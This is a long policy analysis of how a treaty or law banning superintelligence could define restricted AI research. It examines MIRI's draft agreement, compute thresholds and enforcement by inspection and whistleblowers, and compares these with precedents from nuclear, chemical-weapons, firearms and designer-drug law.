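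A new international office would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research within their borders, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it, or help anyone abroad to do it. These rules would stop a company from splitting a project between a laboratory in one country and chips in another.

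Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it. But the exemption covers only work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", so someone would still have to decide which work advances them.

### A list of approved methods

For larger training runs, those above 10²² operations, MIRI would replace that judgment with a list of approved techniques. Developers could use a new technique only after the agreement's technical body added it to the list. Before a run began, the developer would have to submit its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would only have to check whether the code matched the list, without judging what the developer hoped to achieve.

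The list covers only methods that change a model's parameters, so it would not cover the harness that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without retraining the model. MIRI's commentary says that restricted research includes better algorithms for running models, but the corresponding example in Article VIII mentions only training. A better harness can be as valuable as a better model, so the drafters need to make the two passages agree.

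The list also would not apply to small experiments. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Monitoring would begin at ten times that total. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

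However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A researcher who made a discovery in secret would need more chips to find out whether it worked at scale, and inspectors would check the code run on the biggest clusters. The list of prohibited research would therefore do more to stop people from using a discovery than from making it.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and registered plans

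American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who used to do prohibited research, or who worked in neighbouring fields, to find out whether anyone was doing it. A scientist's own government could watch for misconduct. Governments would also track where these scientists worked and place auditors in organisations whose legal projects resembled illegal ones. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and offers of asylum for themselves and their families, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting.

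Scher later catalogued 28 ways of checking compliance. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at exposing secret projects. He suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also includes polygraphs, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

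One of Scher's proposals would make it easier to prosecute researchers who hide their aims. Organisations that do controlled research would have to register their plans before starting. If inspectors later found prohibited work, either the authorities had wrongly approved it or the researchers had evaded registration. In the second case, a prosecutor could show the jury the undeclared experiment without having to reconstruct the researchers' aims. Officials would still have to predict where each registered project might lead, which he admits is inherently difficult.

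Interviews and informants are useful only while people do the research. If AI systems could do it alone, a secret project would need computing power but few or no human experts, so there might be nobody to interview or to act as an informant. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

### Deciding what counts as AGI research

TsviBT welcomed MIRI's draft and summarised its approach to research as having a committee decide what counts as AGI research and then banning that. He asked what category the committee could use, and offered some candidates that he described as bad ideas meant to prompt better ones.

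The law could require developers to declare a specific task, such as driving a car, and not one as broad as predicting text. It could require them to show that their system depends on knowledge of its field, by removing that knowledge and demonstrating that the system stops working. Or it could forbid any system that other researchers could copy into a different field and use successfully there.

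He also expected the committee to face heavy pressure to restrict less, and worried that it could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. One author replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and would probably work on them next.

MIRI has not published an answer since. Scher's June 2026 paper treats the choice of which research to restrict as "out of scope", and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the paper does not recommend specific restrictions. MIRI's list of publications, with entries up to September 2026, contains no paper that makes that choice. Scher had already acknowledged in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that benign and dangerous AI are hard to tell apart.

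The table applies two of TsviBT's boundaries to AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts protein shapes, and to Llama 3.1, Meta's general language model.

| Boundary | AlphaFold 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must declare a specific task | Allowed: it predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | Forbidden: predicting text is too broad |
| The system must not work well in another field | Allowed if "system" means the trained model; doubtful if it includes the methods inside it | Forbidden: the same model can write code, translate and answer medical questions |

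Both boundaries seem to separate the two finished models, but they work less well on the research behind those models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, on which Llama is built, in a 2017 paper mainly about translation. They could truthfully have declared that their task was translating English into German, so the most important recent step towards general AI would have been legal under the first boundary.

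The second boundary might have stopped the transformer, but only after someone had tried it in another field. It could also have stopped AlphaFold 2, which uses a version of the transformer's central mechanism to compare parts of a protein. If officials looked only at the trained model, which cannot generate text, a laboratory could develop a powerful new method on proteins and then publish it for language model developers to use.

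MIRI's list offers a way around this problem for larger training runs. A protein laboratory could train its model freely as long as it used approved methods, so it could not use biology as a cover for inventing new ones. However, honest biologists who needed a new method would have to wait for permission.

### The changing definition of gain-of-function research

Restrictions on research into dangerous viruses have already led to a long argument over which experiments they cover. *Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as making a flu virus spread more easily. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work in January 2012. They planned to pause for 60 days but continued for about a year, according to *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of earlier controls on science.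 A US government funding pause followed from 2014 to 2017.

The government has changed its definition several times. The table compares three versions.

| Policy | What it covered | What fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 | Work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses that could reasonably be expected to make them more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals | Other pathogens, and most tests of naturally occurring viruses |
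| Review framework, 2017 | Work expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill | Viruses considered unlikely to do both, surveillance, and vaccine development |
| Executive order, 2025 | Work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven dangerous results | Work whose consequences officials consider minor |

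The 2014 pause was too broad in some respects. It stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them continue. Five of the ten concerned the MERS virus. Researchers needed infected mice to test drugs and vaccines, but adapting the virus to mice could count as making it more dangerous.

The 2017 framework could apply to research on any pathogen, but only if the expected result was much more serious. Officials sent only three projects to the special review in about the framework's first four years.

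The NIH considered EcoHealth Alliance's experiments in Wuhan to be outside both the pause and the 2017 framework. The researchers put parts of newly discovered bat coronaviruses into a related virus. During the pause, EcoHealth had argued that nobody had shown the original virus to infect people. In one later experiment, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than those given the original. The NIH said in 2021 that this was unexpected and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately, but maintained that the work did not meet the 2017 definition. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018.

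Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argues that the work met both definitions. In May 2021 Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had paid for it, told the Senate that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan laboratory. Three years later the NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that it had, if the term was used in its generic sense. The two statements are compatible if Fauci meant the regulatory definition. (The NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. The origin of the pandemic is a separate dispute.)

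The history gives TsviBT's worry some support. The agency that decided whether an experiment was restricted also wanted to fund it, and relied on the scientists who proposed the experiment to help predict the result. MIRI's committee would depend on AI researchers in the same way. But it would include American and Chinese representatives, who would have reasons to challenge each other's exemptions, though they might also agree to protect research both countries wanted.

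Political pressure can also broaden a definition. A US government policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. His order applies to research that will "seek or achieve" a dangerous result, so a study can fall under it because of either the scientist's aim or the outcome. That July, the NIH moved to suspend dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. A committee on AI research could likewise allow too much under one government and stop ordinary work under the next.

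These rules controlled federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could often ignore them. MIRI wants governments to penalize anyone who does prohibited research, which would make these arguments over wording more serious.

### Free speech and scientific freedom

Scientists exchange ideas by publishing and teaching, so a ban on research can become a ban on speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that a law letting the US government classify AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning an order that blocks speech beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

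A government would struggle to prove that a paper on training methods would cause immediate harm, because the danger might depend on years of further work by other people. The closest precedent is from 1979, when the US government asked a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge agreed, partly because wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed his decision. Supporters of an AI ban could make the same argument about irreversible harm, but they would be making it about a technology that hasn't been built, whereas hydrogen bombs were known to work.

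Computer code may also count as speech. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program abroad. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech. Mark and Scher note that the case set no binding precedent, because it ended before the Supreme Court could consider it. A federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that ruling is binding only in the four states of its circuit. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind AI models but not the models' weights.

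Signing a treaty would not remove these constitutional limits, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The clause in MIRI's draft against teaching and publishing prohibited research would therefore be much harder to defend in American courts than the draft's limits on training runs.

A legislature could avoid much of this trouble by regulating experiments rather than ideas. Universities already require approval for experiments on people, but anyone may write about such experiments. An AI law could similarly forbid unapproved training while letting researchers discuss and publish the method.

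Critics of research bans object more broadly that nobody can know which useful discoveries a ban will prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone who puts that risk as low as Ball does would reasonably reject such restrictions. Scher also warns that governments could use the tools for monitoring researchers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. He thinks automated checks could reduce that risk by showing human inspectors only suspected violations.

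Leaving researchers free to publish would limit that surveillance, but it would also let a prohibited idea spread. If someone in California published a training method that needed only eight chips, the state could stop local companies from using it, but people in other countries could try it in a back room.

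## How other prohibitions drew their lines

Supporters of precise limits on AI often cite nuclear arms control as proof that such limits work. Hernandez, who wants to ban specified dangerous features instead of outcomes, gives four examples in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, none of which is a treaty's definition of what it forbids: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, nuclear tests with zero yield, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. People have found ways around the precise lines in laws against chemical weapons, assault rifles and designer drugs.

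### Nuclear weapons

The main ban on acquiring nuclear weapons is a general principle. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them or any other nuclear explosive device. The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon or set a minimum amount of material, so a country that made a bomb from 5 kg of plutonium would still violate it.

The 8 kg and 25 kg figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) calls them "significant quantities", the approximate amounts at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, and it uses them to set inspection goals. The 25 kg figure counts only the uranium-235 in enriched uranium, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched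 to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. According to its foreword, the glossary has "no legal status".

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the agency's figure for plutonium, 8 kg, is more than the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often describe it as that minimum. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg. If the IAEA halved its figure to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change to the figure is politically contentious.

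In countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, so the figures do not give these countries an allowance of 7.9 kg. Inspectors compare the records with measured stocks partly to catch anyone who removes a little at a time. Under MIRI's limits on training compute, by contrast, a developer with approval could legally train up to the limit.

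The first article of the 1996 test-ban treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define either, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The United States decided that a definition was "unnecessary, and probably would be problematic", according to an American analysis of the treaty reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The treaty does not contain the words "zero yield". That interpretation rests on the negotiating record and a proposal that President Clinton made in August 1995, according to the Arms Control Association.

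Even a zero-yield standard allows some release of nuclear energy. According to the American analysis, experiments in which lasers ignite tiny pellets of fuel are not explosions. In December 2022, a pellet at the National Ignition Facility in California released about 3 million joules, roughly as much as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT.

The words "any other nuclear explosion" close a loophole that India's 1974 test illustrates. India said it needed nuclear explosives for work such as mining and digging canals. *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* (Hafeez, 2024) recounts that the head of the team that conducted the test confirmed in 1997 that it had been a weapons test. A 1963 treaty already covered explosions for any purpose, but not underground ones. During the 1990s negotiations, China tried to keep an exception for peaceful explosions but eventually accepted the complete ban.

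The negotiators rejected a ban on preparing for a test because they thought it unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence cannot make the same choice, because they want to stop companies during preparation.

*Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that the treaty has not entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Its monitoring stations already operate and detected all six North Korean tests. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 in a large underground chamber, which would have muffled the signal. China denied it. The stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but their data can be used to identify a cause confidently only for events equivalent to at least about 500 tonnes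 of TNT. Settling the dispute would require a site inspection, not a better definition of "explosion", and inspectors cannot visit until the treaty is in force.

The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 countries that limits exports. The MTCR calls itself an informal political understanding. It is not legally binding and has no verification system. Its members rarely export missiles that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, but remain free to build them for themselves.

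Manufacturers have designed missiles to stay just under these limits. *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, published by Russia's state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, lists a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg for the export version of the Iskander. Russia's own version can carry 480–700 kg over 400–500 km, according to *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, a profile by the American think tank CSIS.

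Russia and India also limited their joint BrahMos missile to 290 km, because Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. India joined in 2016, and The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* quoted sources saying that a longer range would need only "slight re-engineering". Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km* reported that by March 2017 the missile had flown more than 400 km, after changes to its software and smaller components in its propulsion system. A legislator who sets a numerical limit for AI should expect models that are just as easy to upgrade past it.

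In addition to the figures, the MTCR guidelines set a strong presumption against exporting any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government believes is intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Since 2003, the regime has also required every member to have export controls that can cover unlisted goods on the same grounds.

Governments can also weaken a numerical limit by reinterpreting it. In July 2020 the United States began treating some large drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as less sensitive, partly to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), written by the assistant secretary of state who had worked on the change, presented it as a responsible way to implement the guidelines.

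A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors could watch and count them. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia claimed that the missile's maximum range was 480 km, just below the banned range.

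The nuclear record therefore supports a narrower claim than Hernandez's. Numbers help inspectors decide where to look and officials decide which exports to allow, and a treaty can use them to ban a class of weapon that both sides already own. But the bans on acquiring and testing nuclear weapons are both written in general terms.

### Chemical weapons

Early bans on poison gas were easy to evade because they described how an army would deliver it. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 prohibited projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In October 1914 the German army fired shells that combined an irritant with shrapnel, so spreading the irritant was not their only object. In April 1915, near Ypres, it released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles.

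The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons primarily by their intended purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and exempts it only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. Chlorine that a waterworks may keep to disinfect water becomes a chemical weapon if somebody intends to gas people with it. The quantity clause gives inspectors something to measure, since a laboratory that needs nerve agent to test gas masks cannot justify keeping tonnes of it.

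Inspectors cannot visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so the Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient in making plastics. A country must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. The schedules determine what countries report and where inspectors go, but they do not define a chemical weapon. Chlorine, for example, is in none of them, but in 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used it as a chemical weapon in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

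The Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, were also missing from the schedules. In March 2018 attackers used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The Skripals survived, but a woman named Dawn Sturgess died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

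The attack was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but countries had no duty to declare Novichoks as Schedule 1 chemicals. In November 2019 the Convention's members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, based on one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. Three entries cover Novichoks and the fourth a different group of nerve agents. Some entries define a whole family by its chemical structure, so a small change to a molecule does not take it off the list.

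The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. The OPCW found that the nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny that August was similar in structure to the newly listed Novichoks, but not on the list. The general purpose criterion also covered this agent.

Governments can also dispute the purpose. The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas containing a fentanyl-like drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. It took the Convention's members until 2021 to decide that law enforcement excludes using such drugs as aerosols. The argument over gain-of-function research also depended on judgments about purpose.

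By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty's drafting only partly explains this success, because many armies had already concluded that chemical weapons were of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. AI companies, by contrast, expect superintelligence to be enormously valuable.

A purpose test would also work poorly for AI, because a company that built a superintelligence would almost certainly intend it for science, medicine or business, which the Convention would count as peaceful. The test-ban treaty is a closer model for people who fear losing control of such a system, because it forbids nuclear explosions whatever their purpose.

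### The 1994 assault weapons ban

The US ban on assault weapons, which lasted from September 1994 to September 2004, relied on lists without a general principle behind them. It named particular guns, including the Colt AR-15 rifle and the TEC-9 pistol, and covered copies of them. It also covered any semi-automatic rifle (one that fires a single shot for each pull of the trigger) that accepted a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features:

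- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that stuck out conspicuously below the action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

A gunsmith or a manufacturer could check these features in a minute. Companies kept the pistol grip, left off the bayonet mount and flash suppressor, and sold rifles that fired the same ammunition just as fast. The maker of the TEC-9 called its redesigned pistol the AB-10, for "after ban". In 2002 two men who shot people at random around Washington used a Bushmaster rifle that complied with the law.

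The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the US Justice Department in 2004. In the cities he studied, the share of gun crimes that involved assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%, mostly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. He found it harder to judge the effect on rifles, because criminals rarely used them and the legal replacements were so similar. Before the ban, assault weapons accounted for at most about 8% of gun crime. Koper could not clearly credit the law with any of the decline in gun violence, and expected that renewing it would have a small effect at best.

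In 2019 Charles DiMaggio and colleagues reported that deaths in mass shootings were 70% less likely during the ban, but RAND, which reviews research on gun policy, considers the evidence on such bans inconclusive.

The same law banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. This limit was just as precise but much more directly related to the harm, because magazine size affects how many people someone can shoot before reloading. Koper considered it the more important part of the law. Its effect was slow to appear because people could still buy and sell the millions of larger magazines already in circulation, and dealers could import more. An AI ban that exempted existing models would have the same weakness if developers could build on them.

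California's rifle restrictions show how manufacturers can design around a precise line. The state restricted rifles with detachable magazines, but its regulations treated a magazine as fixed if removing it required a tool, and they counted a bullet as a tool. Manufacturers fitted a recessed catch, called a bullet button, that the owner could press with the tip of a cartridge. California changed the law in 2016.

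### Designer drugs

Drug laws began with lists of named substances, and chemists responded by altering the molecules. In March 2011 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily banned five synthetic substitutes for cannabis, including JWH-018. Producers turned to AM-2201, which is JWH-018 with one hydrogen atom replaced by fluorine. Congress banned it in July 2012. Sellers then turned to XLR-11, which the DEA banned in May 2013. By the end of 2024 the European Union's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new drugs.

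Congress had tried to solve this problem with the Analogue Act of 1986. The Act lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a banned one if sellers intend people to consume it and its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most restricted categories. Most courts also require a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or proof that the defendant claimed or intended such an effect. Prosecutors can therefore bring cases over drugs that did not exist when Congress passed the law.

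Chemists have no standard measure of "substantially similar", the term used in the Federal Analogue Act. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), experts disagreed about whether a stimulant called AET was similar enough to two controlled hallucinogens. A federal judge in Colorado held that the Act was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET and dismissed the charges. The DEA then added AET to the list of controlled substances. Appeals courts have generally upheld the Act since, but juries still have to decide which chemist's testimony to accept when experts disagree.

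In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court said prosecutors could prove a seller had the necessary knowledge in two ways. They could show that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and what made it an analogue, even if he thought it was legal. Stephen McFadden had received a 33-month prison sentence for supplying "bath salts" to a video shop in Virginia. The Court sent his case back because the jury's instructions had not required proof of either kind of knowledge. It also said that requiring proof of knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness.

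If courts took the same approach to an AI ban, prosecutors could convict an engineer who knew what her model could do but believed it was legal, just as they could convict a chemist who knew a substance's formula but misread the law.

Governments have also banned whole chemical families. In 2018 the DEA temporarily outlawed variants of fentanyl that differed in any of five specified ways, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. China banned fentanyl variants as a class in 2019. American police then found far fewer new variants, but illegal laboratories continued to make ordinary fentanyl, and some sellers turned to nitazenes, powerful opioids with a different structure. A family definition covers small changes to a molecule that a list of names can miss, but it does not cover a molecule from outside the family. An AI definition based on today's language models would similarly miss a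 general system built another way.

### Why the AI case is harder

In all four cases, lawmakers had an example of what they wanted to forbid. The first nuclear explosion took place in 1945, and legislators could examine an AR-15. Under the Analogue Act, a chemist compares a new drug with a listed one, but no superintelligence exists to compare with a new model. A law could prohibit anything substantially more capable than an existing model such as Astra, but it would then ban progress beyond Astra whether or not the result was superintelligent.

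Scher notes that governments own the world's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and that more powerful AI systems tend to be more useful as well as more dangerous. He says the market for ozone-depleting chemicals was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out. Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing the value of a company's shares with a market's sales exaggerates the difference, but companies facing a ban on superintelligence would have more to lose than the chemical makers did.

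The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb has also changed far more slowly than the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given capability. The IAEA's figures for enriched uranium date from at least 1980, and inspectors still use them. MIRI assumes that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold every year. At that rate, the 8 kg of plutonium needed for a bomb would have shrunk to 0.14 grams within ten years. A fixed figure for training compute might therefore be useless before a treaty took effect.

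Finally, lawmakers in the other cases could repair a failed definition after somebody had exploited it. Some repairs took a long time.

| What exposed the gap | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gas released from cylinders at Ypres, April 1915 | The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925, banned the use of poison gas by any method | 10 years |
| India's "peaceful" underground nuclear test, May 1974 | The test-ban treaty of September 1996 covers such tests but is not in force | 22 years so far to agree the text, and longer to apply it |
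| Switch to AM-2201 after the March 2011 drug ban | Congress banned AM-2201 in July 2012 | 16 months |
| Novichok attack in Salisbury, March 2018 | New entries in the schedules took effect in June 2020 | 27 months |
| Redesigned rifles after the 1994 ban | None before the ban expired in 2004 | Never repaired |

People died while some of these gaps were open, but governments survived and could close them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence do not assume the same would be true of gaps in their ban. A legislature can repeal a ban that proves too broad, and some effects are easy to reverse. Manufacturers went back to fitting bayonet mounts when the assault weapons ban expired, for example. But an unnecessary ban on AI could do damage that repeal would not undo, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a medicine the ban had delayed.

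## Combining a principle with thresholds that can be changed

A legislature can ban superintelligence in general terms, set a measurable threshold for which projects officials should examine, and let someone change the threshold when it stops working. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a purpose test with lists of chemicals. Whether the combination is worth the added complexity depends on the drawbacks of each kind of wording and how developers respond to each.

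### The cost of writing, obeying and judging

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, gave the standard economic account in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes the two by timing, since legislators work out a rule's content before anyone acts but leave most of a standard's content for judges to work out afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more to obey and apply, because people have to pay for advice on what a court might decide and the court then has to decide it.

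In simplified form, a threshold is cheaper than a principle when

W_T − W_P < n × (c_P − c_T)

where W is the cost of writing each provision, c is the cost per project of legal advice and official decisions, and n is the number of projects the wording will govern. Suppose a threshold costs $30 million to research and draft and a principle costs $2 million, but each project costs $20,000 to check against the threshold and $420,000 to judge under the principle. The threshold saves $400,000 per project, so it pays for itself after 70 projects.

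The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. Epoch had counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, which would be too few to justify the threshold in this example. Smaller projects are far more common, and Hugging Face alone hosts more than a million models, too many to hold a hearing on each. A law that covers both groups could use a threshold to clear the smaller models quickly and a panel to judge the few dozen above it.

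Whether a threshold is worth writing depends on how many projects appear before its wording goes out of date. If better algorithms make it outdated every year, officials have to repeat most of the work of writing it each time.

### An invented example with 100 systems

Developers change their designs once they know what a ban on superintelligence covers, and failing to stop a dangerous system may do far more damage than stopping a harmless one. Both of these matter more for such a ban than lawyers' fees.

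In an invented example, developers plan 100 systems, of which 5 are dangerous. A fixed threshold stops 4 of the dangerous systems and 10 harmless ones. Once developers adapt, it stops only 2 of the dangerous ones. If a panel instead examines every system and is right 80% of the time, it stops 4 dangerous systems and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. It also delays the 76 harmless systems it approves.

Let stopping a harmless system cost 1 unit, delaying one cost 0.1, and missing a dangerous one cost k.

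| Choice | Dangerous systems missed | Cost of harmless systems stopped or delayed | Total cost | If k = 6 | If k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 5 | 0 | 5k | 30 | 500 |
| Threshold, before developers adapt | 1 | 10 | k + 10 | 16 | 110 |
| Threshold, after they adapt | 3 | 10 | 3k + 10 | 28 | 310 |
| Panel for every system | 1 | 26.6 | k + 26.6 | 32.6 | 126.6 |

Before developers adapt, the threshold is better than the panel at any value of k, because it misses no more dangerous systems than the panel does and interferes less with harmless ones. After they adapt, the panel is better than the weakened threshold when k + 26.6 is less than 3k + 10, that is, when k is above 8.3. The weakened threshold is best when k is between 5 and 8.3, and having no ban is best when k is below 5. If the panel could decide without delay, the weakened threshold would never be the best choice.

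A threshold can instead decide only which systems the panel examines. At first, the panel examines all 5 dangerous systems and 35 harmless ones. After developers adapt, one dangerous system falls below the threshold, so the panel examines 4 and stops 3.2 of them on average. The total cost is 1.8k + 9.8. This is lower than the total cost of the weakened threshold at any value of k, but if k is above 21, having the panel examine every system would lower the total cost further.

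If officials can widen the trigger until it again covers all 5 dangerous systems, along with 45 harmless ones, the panel misses only 1 dangerous system and the total falls to k + 12.6. That is lower than the total for examining everything, whatever the value of k. The power to move the trigger is therefore most valuable to people who think k is large.

This result depends on the panel staying accurate. If developers learned to satisfy the panel too, so that it stopped only 2 of the 5, the combined design would miss as many dangerous systems as the weakened threshold and cost slightly more. The example also leaves out the harm a powerful panel might do, which is Ball's main concern.

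People will not agree on k either. Tegmark's and Ball's rough estimates of the danger differ by a factor of about 9,000.

### The order in which to specify

A law that combines a principle with adjustable thresholds needs four parts. The first is a broad prohibition on superintelligence, however it is built. The second is a measurable threshold above which officials examine a project, though crossing it is not itself a crime. The third is a body with the power to change the threshold, and the fourth is a clause covering developers who arrange their work to stay below it.

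MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, contains versions of all four, though its main trigger forbids training instead of starting an examination. The agreement begins with a promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". It defines superintelligence by its danger, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and leaves the measurable limits to later articles.

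In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues (2024) discuss safety requirements for advanced AI, such as a duty to test models, rather than a ban. They recommend that governments start with high-level principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific as everyone learns what works.

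They base this on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. The first two also hold for superintelligence. The third is much less helpful to a ban, because a ban is meant to stop the developers with the most expertise.

Starting with a principle also requires people who can apply it. LawAI, a research institute, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, and so must start before the technology exists. Officials can enforce a crude compute limit with a much smaller staff. Regulators might therefore have to rely on the threshold at first and use more judgment as they hire experts, which is nearly the reverse of the order Schuett and colleagues recommend.

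### How fast each version could react

Suppose researchers publish a training method that needs only a hundredth of the computing. A model that used to take 10²⁶ operations now takes 10²⁴, which is below the limits in both American bills and in the EU AI Act.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems that must join the testing programme. It would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires passage by both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. By contrast, under a 1996 law, a major federal rule normally takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The proposal stage is also slow. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had taken about four years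 on average to complete the 16 rules it reviewed. Congress could react faster by passing a new law without waiting for the secretary's proposal.

The European Commission can respond in two ways. It can change the compute limit through a *delegated act*, a measure the AI Act empowers it to adopt. The European Parliament and the member states' governments each have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also leave the limit alone and designate a single model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria for designation include the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses have signed up for it. Designation could take weeks instead of months if the Commission knew about the model, but a developer below the limit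 would have less reason to report it.

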